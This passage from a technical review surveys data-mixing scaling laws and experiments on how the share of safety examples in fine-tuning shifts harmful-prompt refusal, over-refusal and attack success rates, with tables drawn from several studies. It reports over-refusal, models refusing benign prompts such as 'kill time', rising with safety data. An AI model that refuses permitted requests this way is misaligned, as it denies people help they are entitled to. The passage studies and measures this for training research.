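A negative $\beta_{ij}$ means that the loss from mixing two domains is lower than their separate effects predict. In RegMix's published runs, the strongest pair was Pile-CC web pages and ArXiv papers, with a coefficient of −2.62. In an even mixture of the two, the predicted loss is 0.66 lower than it would be without the pair term. A similar term could capture how refusals interact with helpful answers to borderline requests, which a purely linear law cannot do.

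Mao and Du also chose the trial mixtures to minimize the average variance of the law's predictions, rather than sampling them at random. In simulations, about 350 of these runs ranked mixtures as well as RegMix's 512, though they also put the saving at about 25%, which would be 384 runs. They trained no new models for the comparison and instead simulated results from their own fitted law plus random noise. The test therefore assumes that the law has the right shape, and they mention that threshold effects could make it wrong. Their design also puts most weights at 0, 0.5 or 1, so for a safety domain, many runs would have no safety data and some would have half or more, but hardly any would have close to 4%.

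Authors tend to find that their own law performs best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an extended linear regression, and in all four test settings its mixtures had lower perplexity than those from the exponential law, RegMix and BiMix. With only a few domains, the exact formula may matter less than whether enough trial runs have safety shares in the range a developer would use.

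### A law for supervised fine-tuning

The laws above come from pretraining. Li and colleagues built theirs for SFT. It starts from the idea that data from other domains can stand in for some of a domain's own data. A mathematics problem written as an instruction, for example, also teaches a model something about following instructions. If domain $i$ has $N_i$ of the $N$ tokens, the law credits it with this much effective data:

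$$N_i^{\text{eff}} = N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}$$

The validation loss then falls as a power of the effective data:

$$\tilde L_i = C_i\,\big(N_i^{\text{eff}}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Each domain has five parameters. $E_i$ is the floor that no amount of data can lower, $C_i$ scales the part above it, and $\beta_i$ sets how fast that part shrinks. The other two, $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$, determine how much the rest of the mixture counts. One term covers all the other domains together, so under the law a token of code helps the model learn refusals as much as a token of chat does. When $k_i$ is positive, as the convexity proof assumes, other data can only help a domain.

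To fit the parameters, Li and colleagues first train a base model on equal amounts of every domain. They then retrain with a third, half, twice and three times as much data from one domain at a time, leaving the others unchanged. This takes $4K+1$ runs for $K$ domains, or 13 for three domains and 25 for six. For each domain, a solver finds the five parameters that best fit its five results, using the Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers. The fit is constrained so that the transferred data never exceeds the real amount of other data.

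In this design, the five runs for a domain all use the same amount of other data, so the term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is constant. The runs can determine that constant but cannot separate $k_i$ from $\alpha_i$, and the law needs both values to predict how transfer grows with a larger budget.

Suppose a safety domain had the published parameters for instruction following and made up 4 million tokens (2%) of a 200-million-token mixture. With the published $\alpha$ of 0.53, the law would add 3.2 million transferred tokens. With an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and $k$ adjusted to match, the law would fit the trial runs equally well but add 12.3 million. An uncertainty of this size would matter much less for a domain with 60 million tokens of its own.

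The parameters for instruction following, from runs with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, are $C = 1.1562$, $k = 0.1948$, $\alpha = 0.5288$, $\beta = 0.0510$ and $E = 1.0967$. The other two domains, mathematics and code, have 660,000 tokens each. Li and colleagues do not state the unit of data size for these parameters, so the table shows the law's output for two possible units.

| Instruction-following tokens | Output with sizes in millions of tokens | Output with sizes in single tokens |
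|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 2.260 | 1.680 |
| 1,320,000 | 2.228 | 1.660 |
| 1,980,000 | 2.207 | 1.649 |

Returns diminish in both columns. With sizes in millions, the first 660,000 additional tokens lower the output by about 0.03, and the next 660,000 lower it by about 0.02.

The law's data sizes are more likely in millions of tokens than in single tokens. All three domains share the same base run, so their fitted curves should give the same value for it if they predict the same quantity. In millions, all three give about 2.26, while in single tokens they give 1.68, 1.92 and 1.81. The agreement also suggests that each curve predicts overall perplexity rather than its own domain's loss, because the three domains' own perplexities are far apart. Still, the parameters are better evidence for the curve's shape than for its absolute values, which look unreliable. The same model had an overall perplexity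 of 2.515 after training on 5 million tokens, although the law predicts a value below 2.26 for that much data.

With the parameters in hand, choosing the weights for a data budget $N_0$ means solving

$$\min_{w \in \Delta^K}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[C_i\big(w_i N_0 + k_i (N_0 - w_i N_0)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i\Big]$$

The sum is convex when every $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Li and colleagues use sequential least squares programming, which repeatedly minimizes a quadratic approximation of the objective, subject to the constraints on the weights. They also prove, in a result called "No Domains Left Behind", that a domain can get zero weight only if adding its data would lower the total loss no faster than adding data from the domains already in use. This protects a safety domain from neglect, but only as measured by loss.

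### Tests against a grid

Li and colleagues tested the law on instruction following, mathematics and code. They used four models, from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. For each of the twelve combinations of model and budget, they trained on the law's weights and on 21 mixtures from a grid with steps of 12.5%. On average, the law's mixture had an overall perplexity 0.66% above that of the best grid mixture. In two of the combinations, it had a lower perplexity than every grid mixture.

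The gap grew with the budget, although the paper describes it as not growing much. Averaged over the four models, it was 0.27% at 5 million tokens, 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million. The law's mixture was furthest behind, by 2.1%, for the smallest Qwen model at the largest budget. Some loss of accuracy is understandable, because the trial runs had only about 2 million tokens each and the law had to extrapolate up to a hundredfold. The smallest weight in the grid was 12.5%, so this test does not show how accurate the law is at the low shares typical of safety data.

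The best weights shifted less as the budget grew, but a safety share tuned on short runs may still be wrong for a longer one. The law can account for this because it takes the budget as an input, unlike a plain exponential or linear law in the weights.

The objective can also favour some domains by multiplying their losses by larger factors. In a case study with 10 million tokens, Li and colleagues counted only the loss on medical questions. Their fitted law predicted the lowest loss with 32.3% medical data and 67.7% general instructions. That mixture had slightly lower perplexity than purely medical data (5.42 against 5.48) and about the same accuracy (76.8% against 76.4%). A mixture chosen only to minimise safety loss might also include a good deal of general data.

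### Safety data in the Tülu 3 experiment

Li and colleagues also reweighted Tülu 3's SFT data, divided into six domains: general, knowledge recall, mathematics, code, precise instruction following, and safety. They compared their weights with three baselines, which were the original proportions, equal numbers of tokens per domain, and equal numbers of examples per domain. The three models had 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, so most of this evidence comes from larger models than is usual in this field. Each cell below gives the perplexity on held-out safety data (lower is better), followed by the downstream safety score (higher is better).

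| Mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 2.355 / 43.9 | 2.214 / 47.4 | 2.433 / 53.5 |
| Equal tokens | 2.670 / 41.4 | 2.312 / 49.0 | 2.546 / 56.4 |
| Equal examples | 3.171 / 43.9 | 2.380 / 51.8 | 2.491 / 54.3 |
| Weights from the law | 2.235 / 45.3 | 2.231 / 52.7 | 2.239 / 56.1 |

The fitted law's weights raised the safety score above the original mixture's on all three models, but perplexity predicted the score poorly. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the original mixture had the best safety perplexity and the worst safety score. On Qwen, the equal-token mixture had the worst perplexity and the best score. The two measures agreed better on the smallest model, where the law's weights gave the best perplexity and the best score.

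The score is a weak measure of safety training. It averages ToxiGen, the test of toxic text, and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmful or harmless requests, so a mixture could push over-refusal very high without visibly changing the score.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because the law gave safety data so much weight and the experiment did not measure over-refusal. According to the appendix, safety data for the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 4.65% of the tokens to 25.25%, the largest weight of the six, while mathematics fell from 57.77% to 12.81%. Safety examples are short, so their share of the examples was larger still. In the equal-examples mixture, safety data was one sixth of the examples but only 6.04% of the tokens. If average lengths were the same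 in the other mixtures, safety data went from about 15% of the examples to about 47%.

The objective helps explain such a large weight. It weights the losses of all six domains equally, so safety accounts for a sixth of the target however little safety data there was initially. Mathematics already had more than half the tokens and was well past the point where more data lowers its loss fastest, so the optimizer could move weight elsewhere. As with DoReMi, the resulting share depends on how quickly loss on the safety text can fall, not on any decision about how cautious the model should be.

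Safety perplexity on the 70-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 2.214 to 2.231, although the model was trained on more than five times as many safety tokens and the law predicts a fall. The change is small enough to be noise, but repetition could also have caused it. Li and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and repeated examples where a domain ran short, so each safety example would have appeared about 5.4 times as often as in the original mixture. Their law counts repeated tokens as new. A limit of four repeats, like the one in Olmix, would have capped the safety weight at about 19% of the tokens.

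They suspect repetition in another domain as well. The weight of precise instruction following rose from 2.05% to 15.63%, yet the 70-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of that skill, dropped from 65.3 to 51.2. Its perplexity on the same domain improved from 2.167 to 2.056, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop. Across the six downstream tests, this model averaged 63.8 with the law's weights, 61.1 with the original proportions and 63.6 with equal tokens.

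### When validation loss and test scores diverge

The same experiment on Orca, a collection assembled from four older datasets, gave a less favorable result. Validation loss did not track downstream scores. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the law's weights gave the lowest average perplexity of the four mixtures (1.643) but a lower average test score than the original proportions (54.8 against 57.2). The safety score, which again combined ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, fell from 51.1 to 44.3. On the other two models, the law's weights also gave no better average score than the original proportions.

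Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the validation data and the tests. Orca's domains are datasets rather than skills, and one of them, FLAN, contains many kinds of task. A lower loss on FLAN is therefore weak evidence of which ability has improved. They recommend defining each domain by a skill, as in Tülu 3, and collecting validation data that closely resembles the test.

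Although Tülu 3's safety domain is defined by a skill, perplexity on that domain did not predict the safety score for the two larger models. The tests probably had too little in common with the safety data, which consists of requests and responses rather than multiple-choice questions.

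## How refusal changes with the safety share when the aim is to raise it

The fitted law gave safety data a quarter of the tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the experiment did not measure over-refusal. Other researchers have trained models with 1.7 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of safety data and tested their responses directly. In most of these experiments, refusal of harmful prompts rises steeply with a fairly small amount of safety data and then flattens, while over-refusal keeps rising. The effect of the safety share is harder to isolate because the number of safety examples, the total amount of data and the length of training often change with it.

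### Adding safety examples to a fixed general set

In their experiment with 20,000 general examples and up to 2,000 safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The three models behaved similarly, so the main results are for the smaller LLaMA.

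The researchers read the first 50 responses to a set of malicious instructions from a model fine-tuned without safety data and judged 44 of them unsafe. For the full tests, they trained a classifier to rate the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave similar results. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples (a share of 0.5%), and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%) reduced it substantially. The classifier rates how harmful a response is, not whether it refuses, so these results are closer to a measure of harmful compliance than of harmful-prompt refusal.

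Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. The test used 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, ten of each of five types, such as figurative language ("kill time"). With 2,000 safety examples, a share of 9.1%, the model showed exaggerated caution on more than half of the prompts. A rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the exact level is uncertain. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because the training set had too few examples resembling the XSTest prompts.

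General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's, the corresponding win rates were 30.2% and 33.0%, a difference within the noise. A mixture search that used only these scores would have had no basis for preferring 500 safety examples to 2,000.

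The experiment also does not show whether 500 safety examples would be enough in a much larger mixture. They would make up 0.02% of Olmo 3's SFT set, which has 2.27 million examples. Bianchi and colleagues did not test whether larger models need more safety examples either.

In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's developers had also studied the effect of increasing the amount of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues cite the paper as showing that safety data has no significant effect on helpfulness when there is enough helpfulness data, but *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the concern that building safety into post-training affects general performance. Both could be right if more safety data reduces helpfulness on borderline requests but not on ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the LLaMA results.

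### Three mixtures of different sizes

Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model, with safety shares of 0%, 15% and 100%. The data covered six languages. The three mixtures also differed greatly in size:

| Safety share | Safety examples | General examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 15% | 5,457 | 30,000 | 35,457 |
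| 100% | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 |

The paper gives only the total size of each mixture, but the 15% mixture is exactly 30,000 examples larger than the safety set, so it probably contains the whole safety set. If so, going from 0% to 15% adds 5,457 safety examples and removes half the general data, while going from 15% to 100% only removes the rest of the general data. Any difference between the 0% and 100% models could come from the safety examples, the missing general examples or the size of the training set, which is eleven times as large at 0%.

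At the same safety share, the rate of harmful responses still varied with the training method and the choice of training responses. With the 15% mixture, SFT lowered the rate from 31.3% to 13.6%, as judged by GPT-4. DPO after SFT gave almost the same rate, 14.2%, but DPO applied directly to the starting model lowered it only to 22.4%. The training data had two responses per prompt, and SFT normally used the one that GPT-4 preferred. When the researchers picked one at random instead, the rate was 21.0%.

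The type of harmful prompt used in training also affected the result when the safety share stayed constant. With DPO after SFT, training on both globally recognized and culture-specific harms resulted in a 12.9% rate of harmful responses to prompts about global harms. Training only on culture-specific harms resulted in a lower rate, 8.0%, which surprised the researchers.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge, though both GPT-4 and human readers found a large improvement after SFT. In a sample that both judged, GPT-4 labeled 30.8% of responses harmful before SFT and 11.2% after, while the human readers labeled 56.7% harmful before and 25.6% after.

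Aakanksha and colleagues checked helpfulness by having GPT-4 compare responses to 200 general prompts. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with SFT and then DPO to the starting model 71% of the time. The study did not measure over-refusal, which a set of ordinary prompts could easily miss, as the benchmarks did for LLaMA.

### Changing the proportion of refusals in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues measured over-refusal and harmful-prompt refusal across 130 training runs. Their five models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and had already been instruction-tuned, so they refused 70% to 86% of harmful prompts before any new safety training. The main test was AraSafe, which has 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts written in Arabic by people. Operating points below are given as over-refusal/harmful-prompt refusal, in percent.

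In the refusal-only runs, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama passed 80% over-refusal within ten steps, and the two Qwen models passed it by step 30. At 32 examples per step, that is only 320 to 960 refusals. Refusal of harmful prompts rose first. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it rose from 70.0% to 92.0% in ten steps, while over-refusal rose from 8.2% to 18.4%. Over the next five steps, harmful-prompt refusal rose six points to 98.0%, while over-refusal more than doubled to 38.6%.

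The researchers then mixed refusals with helpful answers to benign requests. Refusals are the only safety data in these mixtures, so the safety share is the proportion of refusals.

| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | 20% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4/86.2 | 17.7/92.4 | 25.8/94.7 | 28.1/94.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6/79.6 | 26.1/93.5 | 34.9/96.2 | 35.9/95.5 |
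| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5/71.1 | 22.6/92.0 | 32.4/95.8 | 35.3/96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3/69.9 | 18.8/92.0 | 27.8/95.8 | 30.6/96.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8/74.7 | 8.6/79.0 | 13.3/86.8 | not tested |

In the first four models, most of the rise in harmful-prompt refusal occurs by a 5% safety share. Increasing the share from 5% to 30% adds only 2 to 4 points to harmful-prompt refusal but 10 to 13 points to over-refusal. Fanar's harmful-prompt refusal, by contrast, is still rising at a 25% share (14.9/88.2), and all its mixtures have much lower over-refusal than the starting model. The helpful answers may explain the lower over-refusal, since Fanar began with the highest rate of the five.

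The researchers did not train any model on benign data alone, so the curve has no true 0% point. The "before training" column cannot replace it, because those models were not trained on the benign data that makes up 70% to 95% of the other models' training mixtures. Training on benign data alone might have raised or lowered either refusal rate.

### Selecting a mixture and repeating it

For each model, the selected safety share was the one with the lowest over-refusal among those that produced at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts. This was 5% for four models and 20% for Fanar. Since 5% was the lowest share tested for those four, a smaller share might have been better.

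Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% increases over-refusal by 8 to 23 points for four of the models, and none of Fanar's runs meet it. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% changes nothing for those four. For Fanar, it allows a different run with the same 20% safety share, which reduces over-refusal from 14.0% to 9.4%.

Comparing the selected mixtures with the early steps of refusal-only training suggests that mixing in benign data affects different models differently, although people usually credit it with preventing blanket refusal.

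| Model | Refusals only, stopped early | Selected mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.4/92.0 (step 10) | 18.6/92.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.4/90.1 (step 15) | 22.6/92.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5/92.7 (step 5) | 22.0/92.8 |
| ALLaM 7B | 30.0/92.3 (step 5) | 16.5/92.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 46.3/87.5 (step 5) | 14.0/90.0 |

For the larger Qwen, ten training steps on refusals alone gave nearly the same operating point as the selected mixture. The mixture mainly helped by keeping the model near that point for a whole training run, whereas refusal-only training passed through it in a few steps. For ALLaM and Fanar, the mixture gave a much better trade-off than stopping refusal-only training early. This comparison is only suggestive, because the refusal-only runs used shorter texts and a different number format, and the researchers saved results only every five steps at the start.

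Zbib and colleagues repeated the selected configurations with two more random seeds. The standard deviations were small, at 0.1 to 0.6 points for over-refusal and 0.4 to 1.1 points for harmful-prompt refusal. Four models stayed above the 90% threshold in all three runs. Fanar did so in two and averaged 89.95% across all three.

Other runs with the same proportions varied much more. To test whether the order of the examples mattered, the researchers built four versions of the training file for each of several ratios. None of the versions showed a benefit, but the software reshuffled the data by default, so the files did not guarantee different orders in training. With 20% refusals, the four ALLaM runs had over-refusal between 12.2% and 23.2% and harmful-prompt refusal between 83.9% and 89.4%. In the ratio sweep, the same model with the same share of refusals had 25.8% over-refusal and 94.7%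 harmful-prompt refusal.

The apparent effect of the safety share on ALLaM reversed between two sets of runs. In the ratio sweep, the model refused more harmful prompts with 20% refusals than with 5%. In the four ordering runs, it refused fewer with 20% than with 5%, where it refused 91.6% to 92.7%. Zbib and colleagues warn that their sweeps do not estimate the causal effect of the ratio, because the runs did not all have the same training budget and the records no longer contain the exact number of examples at each ratio.

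Training length can also matter as much as the share. With 30% refusals, one ALLaM run went from 39.9/98.2 at step 50 to 19.5/92.4 at step 200, close to where the 5% mixture ended. Llama's over-refusal instead rose from 35.1% to 42.4% over the same steps, then fell to 37.1% by the end.

The same DPO mixture also affected two models differently. With benign pairs that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, DPO after SFT raised both of Llama's refusal rates, from 22.0/92.8 to 31.3/96.2, but lowered both rates for the smaller Qwen, from 22.6/92.8 to 17.9/86.1.

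### How far the Arabic rates depend on the test

Studies differ partly because they use different prompts. Before training, Fanar was at 28.8/74.7 on AraSafe but at 5.8/93.3 on a separate set of 730 prompts, also in standard Arabic. A developer using the second set would have seen little need for more safety data.

The selected mixtures also worked less well on other forms of Arabic. All the harmful training prompts were translations into the standard written language. On Arabizi, which is Arabic written with Latin letters and numerals, the mixtures raised refusal of harmful prompts for every model, but no model reached 90%. The larger Qwen's refusal rate rose only from 30.0% to 43.3%. The researchers suspect that the translated training data is the cause, but they did not train on harmful prompts in Arabizi to check.

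The automatic judge also introduces some error. On a balanced sample of human-labeled responses, the operating point was 16.7/82.0 according to the judge and 23.3/76.7 according to the human labels. That difference is more than half the change in over-refusal between a 5% and a 30% safety share. Comparisons between mixtures still hold if the judge makes the same error on all of them, but the audit does not test that.

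### Diluting a fixed safety set

Unlike the LLaMA experiment, the one in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* keeps the safety examples constant and changes the amount of general data. After SFT on 291,223 examples in Portuguese, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. A second, much smaller round of SFT then taught it to refuse.

Every version of this second round had 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign requests. General data made up the rest of the mixture, from 10% to 60%. The helpful answers count as safety data here because they are meant to teach the model when not to refuse. As the share of general data rose, the safety share fell from 90% to 40%, and the share of refusals alone fell from 76% to 34%.

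| General data | Safety share | Refusals alone | Total examples (approx.) | Harmful-prompt refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 2,020 | 100% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 2,270 | 100% | between 14.7% and 32.4% |
| 30% | 70% | 59% | 2,600 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 60% | 51% | 3,030 | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 3,640 | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 34% | 4,550 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

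The totals are calculated from the fixed 1,819 safety examples. The 14.7% is calculated from a combined score the paper gives for that mixture. The range for the 20% mixture is based on the paper's description of the curve as falling steadily up to the 50% mixture.

Over-refusal dropped by more than 26 points between the first mixture and the fifth, although both contained the same safety examples. The number of safety examples alone therefore cannot determine over-refusal. The paper recommends 40% general data and gives 40% to 50% as the best range, but treats the exact location of that range as exploratory.

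That caution is justified, because each mixture was trained only once and tested on only 16 harmful and 34 benign prompts. The increase in over-refusal at the end, from 5.9% to 11.8%, is a difference of two prompts. The final released model gives a rough idea of the noise. Its mixture had the same safety examples and almost the same share of general data (48.3%) as the fifth mixture, but it refused 11.8% of the same 34 benign prompts, not 5.9%. On a larger test, the released model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 benign ones.

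The paper describes the proportion of general data as the only variable that changed, but the total amount of data also more than doubled. Each run made three passes over its data, so training on the last mixture took about 2.25 times as many steps as training on the first. More steps on ordinary requests might reduce over-refusal even if the proportions did not matter.

An earlier change to the recipe suggests that over-refusal depends on more than the safety share. Two development versions had almost the same share, about 51% and 52%, but one had 145 helpful answers and the other had 280, with extra copies of examples about people in crisis. On the same small test, over-refusal was 23.5% for the first version and 11.8% for the second.

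The shares in this experiment are also very different from those in a single large SFT mixture. Across both rounds of SFT, safety data is about 0.6% of the examples in every row of the table, so the large differences in over-refusal come from how concentrated the safety data was in the final round. A developer who mixes safety data into the main SFT set, as Olmo 3's developers do, cannot use this curve to choose a target share.

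### Different limits for different kinds of harmful request

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added varying amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. They divided harmful prompts into three groups: those with explicitly harmful content but no malicious intent, those with malicious intent but no explicitly harmful content, and those with both. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmless.

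As the amount of safety data increased, responses to prompts with malicious intent improved quickly and then leveled off, while responses to explicitly harmful content without malicious intent kept getting safer. The paper attributes the difference to the knowledge required. A model can learn to refuse requests with obvious bad intent from a limited number of examples, but handling a question about acetomorphine requires knowing that it is heroin, whereas the similarly named acetaminophen is a common painkiller. If this explanation is right, a mixture can have more than enough safety data for one type of request and too little for another.

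General ability tended to fall as the amount of safety data grew, unlike in the LLaMA experiment. This difference may be because Tan and colleagues used up to 60,000 safety examples, thirty times the most that Bianchi and colleagues used.

In the paper's most striking comparison, on Llama 3 8B, the researchers' own method scored 0.902 with 14,000 safety examples (about 5% of the mixture), and ordinary DPO scored 0.775 with 60,000 (about 19%). We can't learn much about the safety share from this comparison, because the new method also chose a particular balance of the three groups and ignored the training signal from less important parts of each response. Any of these changes could have produced the gain. The score is the proportion of harmless responses and doesn't measure over-refusal, so it cannot confirm the paper's claim that large amounts of safety data make models "over safe", though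 the LLaMA and Arabic results support that claim.

### Comparing the curves

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Where safety on harmful requests leveled off | What over-refusal did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Safety count, 0 to 2,000 (share 0% to 9.1%) | 20,000 general examples | Most of the improvement by 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%) | Rose to more than 50% at 2,000 |
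| Aakanksha and colleagues | Share (0%, 15%, 100%) and total size | Probably the safety count, between 15% and 100% | Three mixtures are too few to tell | Not measured |
| Zbib and colleagues, refusals only | Training steps | 100% refusals | Above 99% by step 10 to 25 | Passed 80% by step 10 to 30 |
| Zbib and colleagues, mixtures | Share of refusals, 5% to 30% | Data sources; counts and training budget uncertain | By 5% in four models; still rising at 25% in Fanar | Higher at larger shares, by 10 to 13 points in four models |
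| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | General data, 10% to 60% (safety share 90% to 40%) | 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers | At 100% for safety shares of 70% and above | Fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the safety share fell, then 11.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Safety count | About 260,000 general examples | Leveled off for malicious intent, not for explicit content | No rate given |

In every experiment that measured both harmful-prompt refusal and over-refusal, the last few points of harmful-prompt refusal came with a large increase in over-refusal. The safety share needed varied by model. Around 5% was enough for LLaMA and four of the Arabic models but too little for Fanar, and the Portuguese experiment did not test shares below 40%. Some of this variation is probably due to the models' starting points, since the Arabic models already refused most harmful prompts and the Portuguese model refused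 almost none.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of the safety share. The LLaMA experiment raised the share and the number of safety examples together. The Portuguese experiment held the number of safety examples constant but changed the total amount of training along with the share. The Arabic experiment may have held the total roughly constant, in which case the share and the number of safety examples also rose together.

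A small grid of training runs could separate the effect of the safety share from that of the number of safety examples. A developer could train on 500 or 2,000 safety examples, each with 10,000 or 40,000 general ones. The mixture of 500 and 10,000 has the same safety share, 4.8%, as the mixture of 2,000 and 40,000, but a quarter of the safety examples. If over-refusal were the same in both, the share would be the better guide. If over-refusal followed the count, the two runs with 2,000 safety examples would have similar over-refusal rates. The larger mixtures also take more steps per pass, so the developer would need to test each model after the same number of steps as well as at the end of training. Each mixture would also need several seeds, because the ALLaM runs with identical proportions differed so much.

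## How much safety data preserves refusal when the aim is another task

The experiments in the previous section used safety data to make models refuse more harmful requests. Many developers instead start with an aligned model, which already refuses most harmful requests, and fine-tune it on another task, such as mathematics problems. The model may then comply with requests it used to refuse, even though the new data contains nothing harmful. A common remedy is to mix in safety examples, and this section covers how many the model needs to keep refusing those requests.

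Papers on this problem mostly report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe response. If a classifier judges whether each response is harmful, this rate is the same as harmful compliance. If a program only searches each response for refusal phrases, the rate is 100% minus harmful-prompt refusal. Neither version measures over-refusal.

### Adding 1% of safety data to GSM8K

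In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models on seven tasks, including the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They used LoRA for one pass over the data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. They mixed task and safety data at a ratio of 100 to 1, so the 7,168 mathematics problems came with about 72 safety examples from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails.

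The table shows attack success rates after training on GSM8K, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and judged by a classifier.

| Safety data (1% share) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| Aegis, random | 5.4% | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 0.9% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 67.7% | 28.5% | 90.1% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 46.0% | 21.4% | 78.0% |
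| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 18.7% | 8.3% | 63.8% |

A 1% share of safety data can protect a model or make it much less safe. Random Aegis examples helped Llama and Mistral a great deal but barely helped Qwen. Random BeaverTails examples more than doubled Llama's attack success rate and nearly doubled Qwen's. The damage extended beyond mathematics, as Llama's average over the seven tasks rose from 20.2% to 59.2%.

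DataRx is a method for choosing safety examples that supply refusals the model lacks. It gives each prompt and response, together called $d$, a refusal score:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)\Big]$$

Here $h^l(d)$ is the model's internal vector for the final token at layer $l$ of $L$. $C_r^l$ is the average vector for 100 refusals of harmful prompts, and $C_c^l$ is the average for 100 harmful answers. The method computes this score for the dataset's response and the model's own response to each prompt, then picks the examples where the dataset response's score exceeds the model's by the most.

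For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the BeaverTails response is a refusal and the model partly engages, which gives a difference of 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, both responses are refusals, and the difference is −0.02. For a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, the model refuses and the difference is −0.27. The BeaverTails response to that question is an attempt to help, so training on it would teach the model to comply.

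A simpler experiment supports the idea behind the method. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues split harmful Aegis prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models, training on the unsafely answered prompts led to lower attack success than training on the refused ones. Because the response never varied, the difference must come from the prompts.

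The comparison with random BeaverTails examples overstates how much the ranking contributes, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful prompts. Balanced refusals are a fairer baseline. Averaged over the seven tasks, Llama's attack success rate was 59.2% with random examples, 27.9% with balanced refusals and 13.7% with DataRx, so much of the improvement comes from leaving out responses that are not refusals. But 27.9% is still worse than the 20.2% without any safety data, so responses that fail to refuse cannot be the only reason that adding safety data raised the rate, unless the classifier that picked out the refusals made many mistakes.

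Poor selection can also make a good dataset much less effective. Llama's average attack success rate was 53.7% with the Aegis examples that had the longest responses, compared with 7.5% with random Aegis examples and 4.3% with DataRx.

Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. Llama's average with BeaverTails examples chosen by DataRx is 13.7% in one table and 17.2% in another. On six of the seven tasks, the Llama and Qwen models trained on DataRx selections also each have the same accuracy to two decimals whether the examples came from Aegis or BeaverTails. So many exact matches are very unlikely with different training data, so one set of accuracies may be a copying error. The large differences in attack success are harder to dismiss, but they have no error bars.

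### Larger shares of safety data

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then varied the share of safety data mixed into GSM8K and measured both attack success and over-refusal on XSTest. A small number of Aegis examples lowered attack success sharply, but larger shares raised it again in some cases. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share grew, though choosing the examples with DataRx reduced the decline. Over-refusal generally rose where attack success fell.

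The researchers suggest that BeaverTails contains noisy examples that interfere with the model's existing safety training. The insect example and the better results with refusals support this. For Aegis, they suggest that the chosen examples cover too few kinds of harm, so the model overfits to them as their number grows. They did not test this explanation, for example by adding the same number of Aegis examples from a wider range of topics.

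The ranking could also contribute to the rise. DataRx takes the highest-scoring examples first, so average quality falls as the share grows. This would not explain a rise with randomly chosen examples, which have the same expected quality at every share. The rise could also be due to random variation between training runs, given how much the ALLaM runs with identical proportions differed in the Arabic experiments.

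### Choosing examples by behavior and topic

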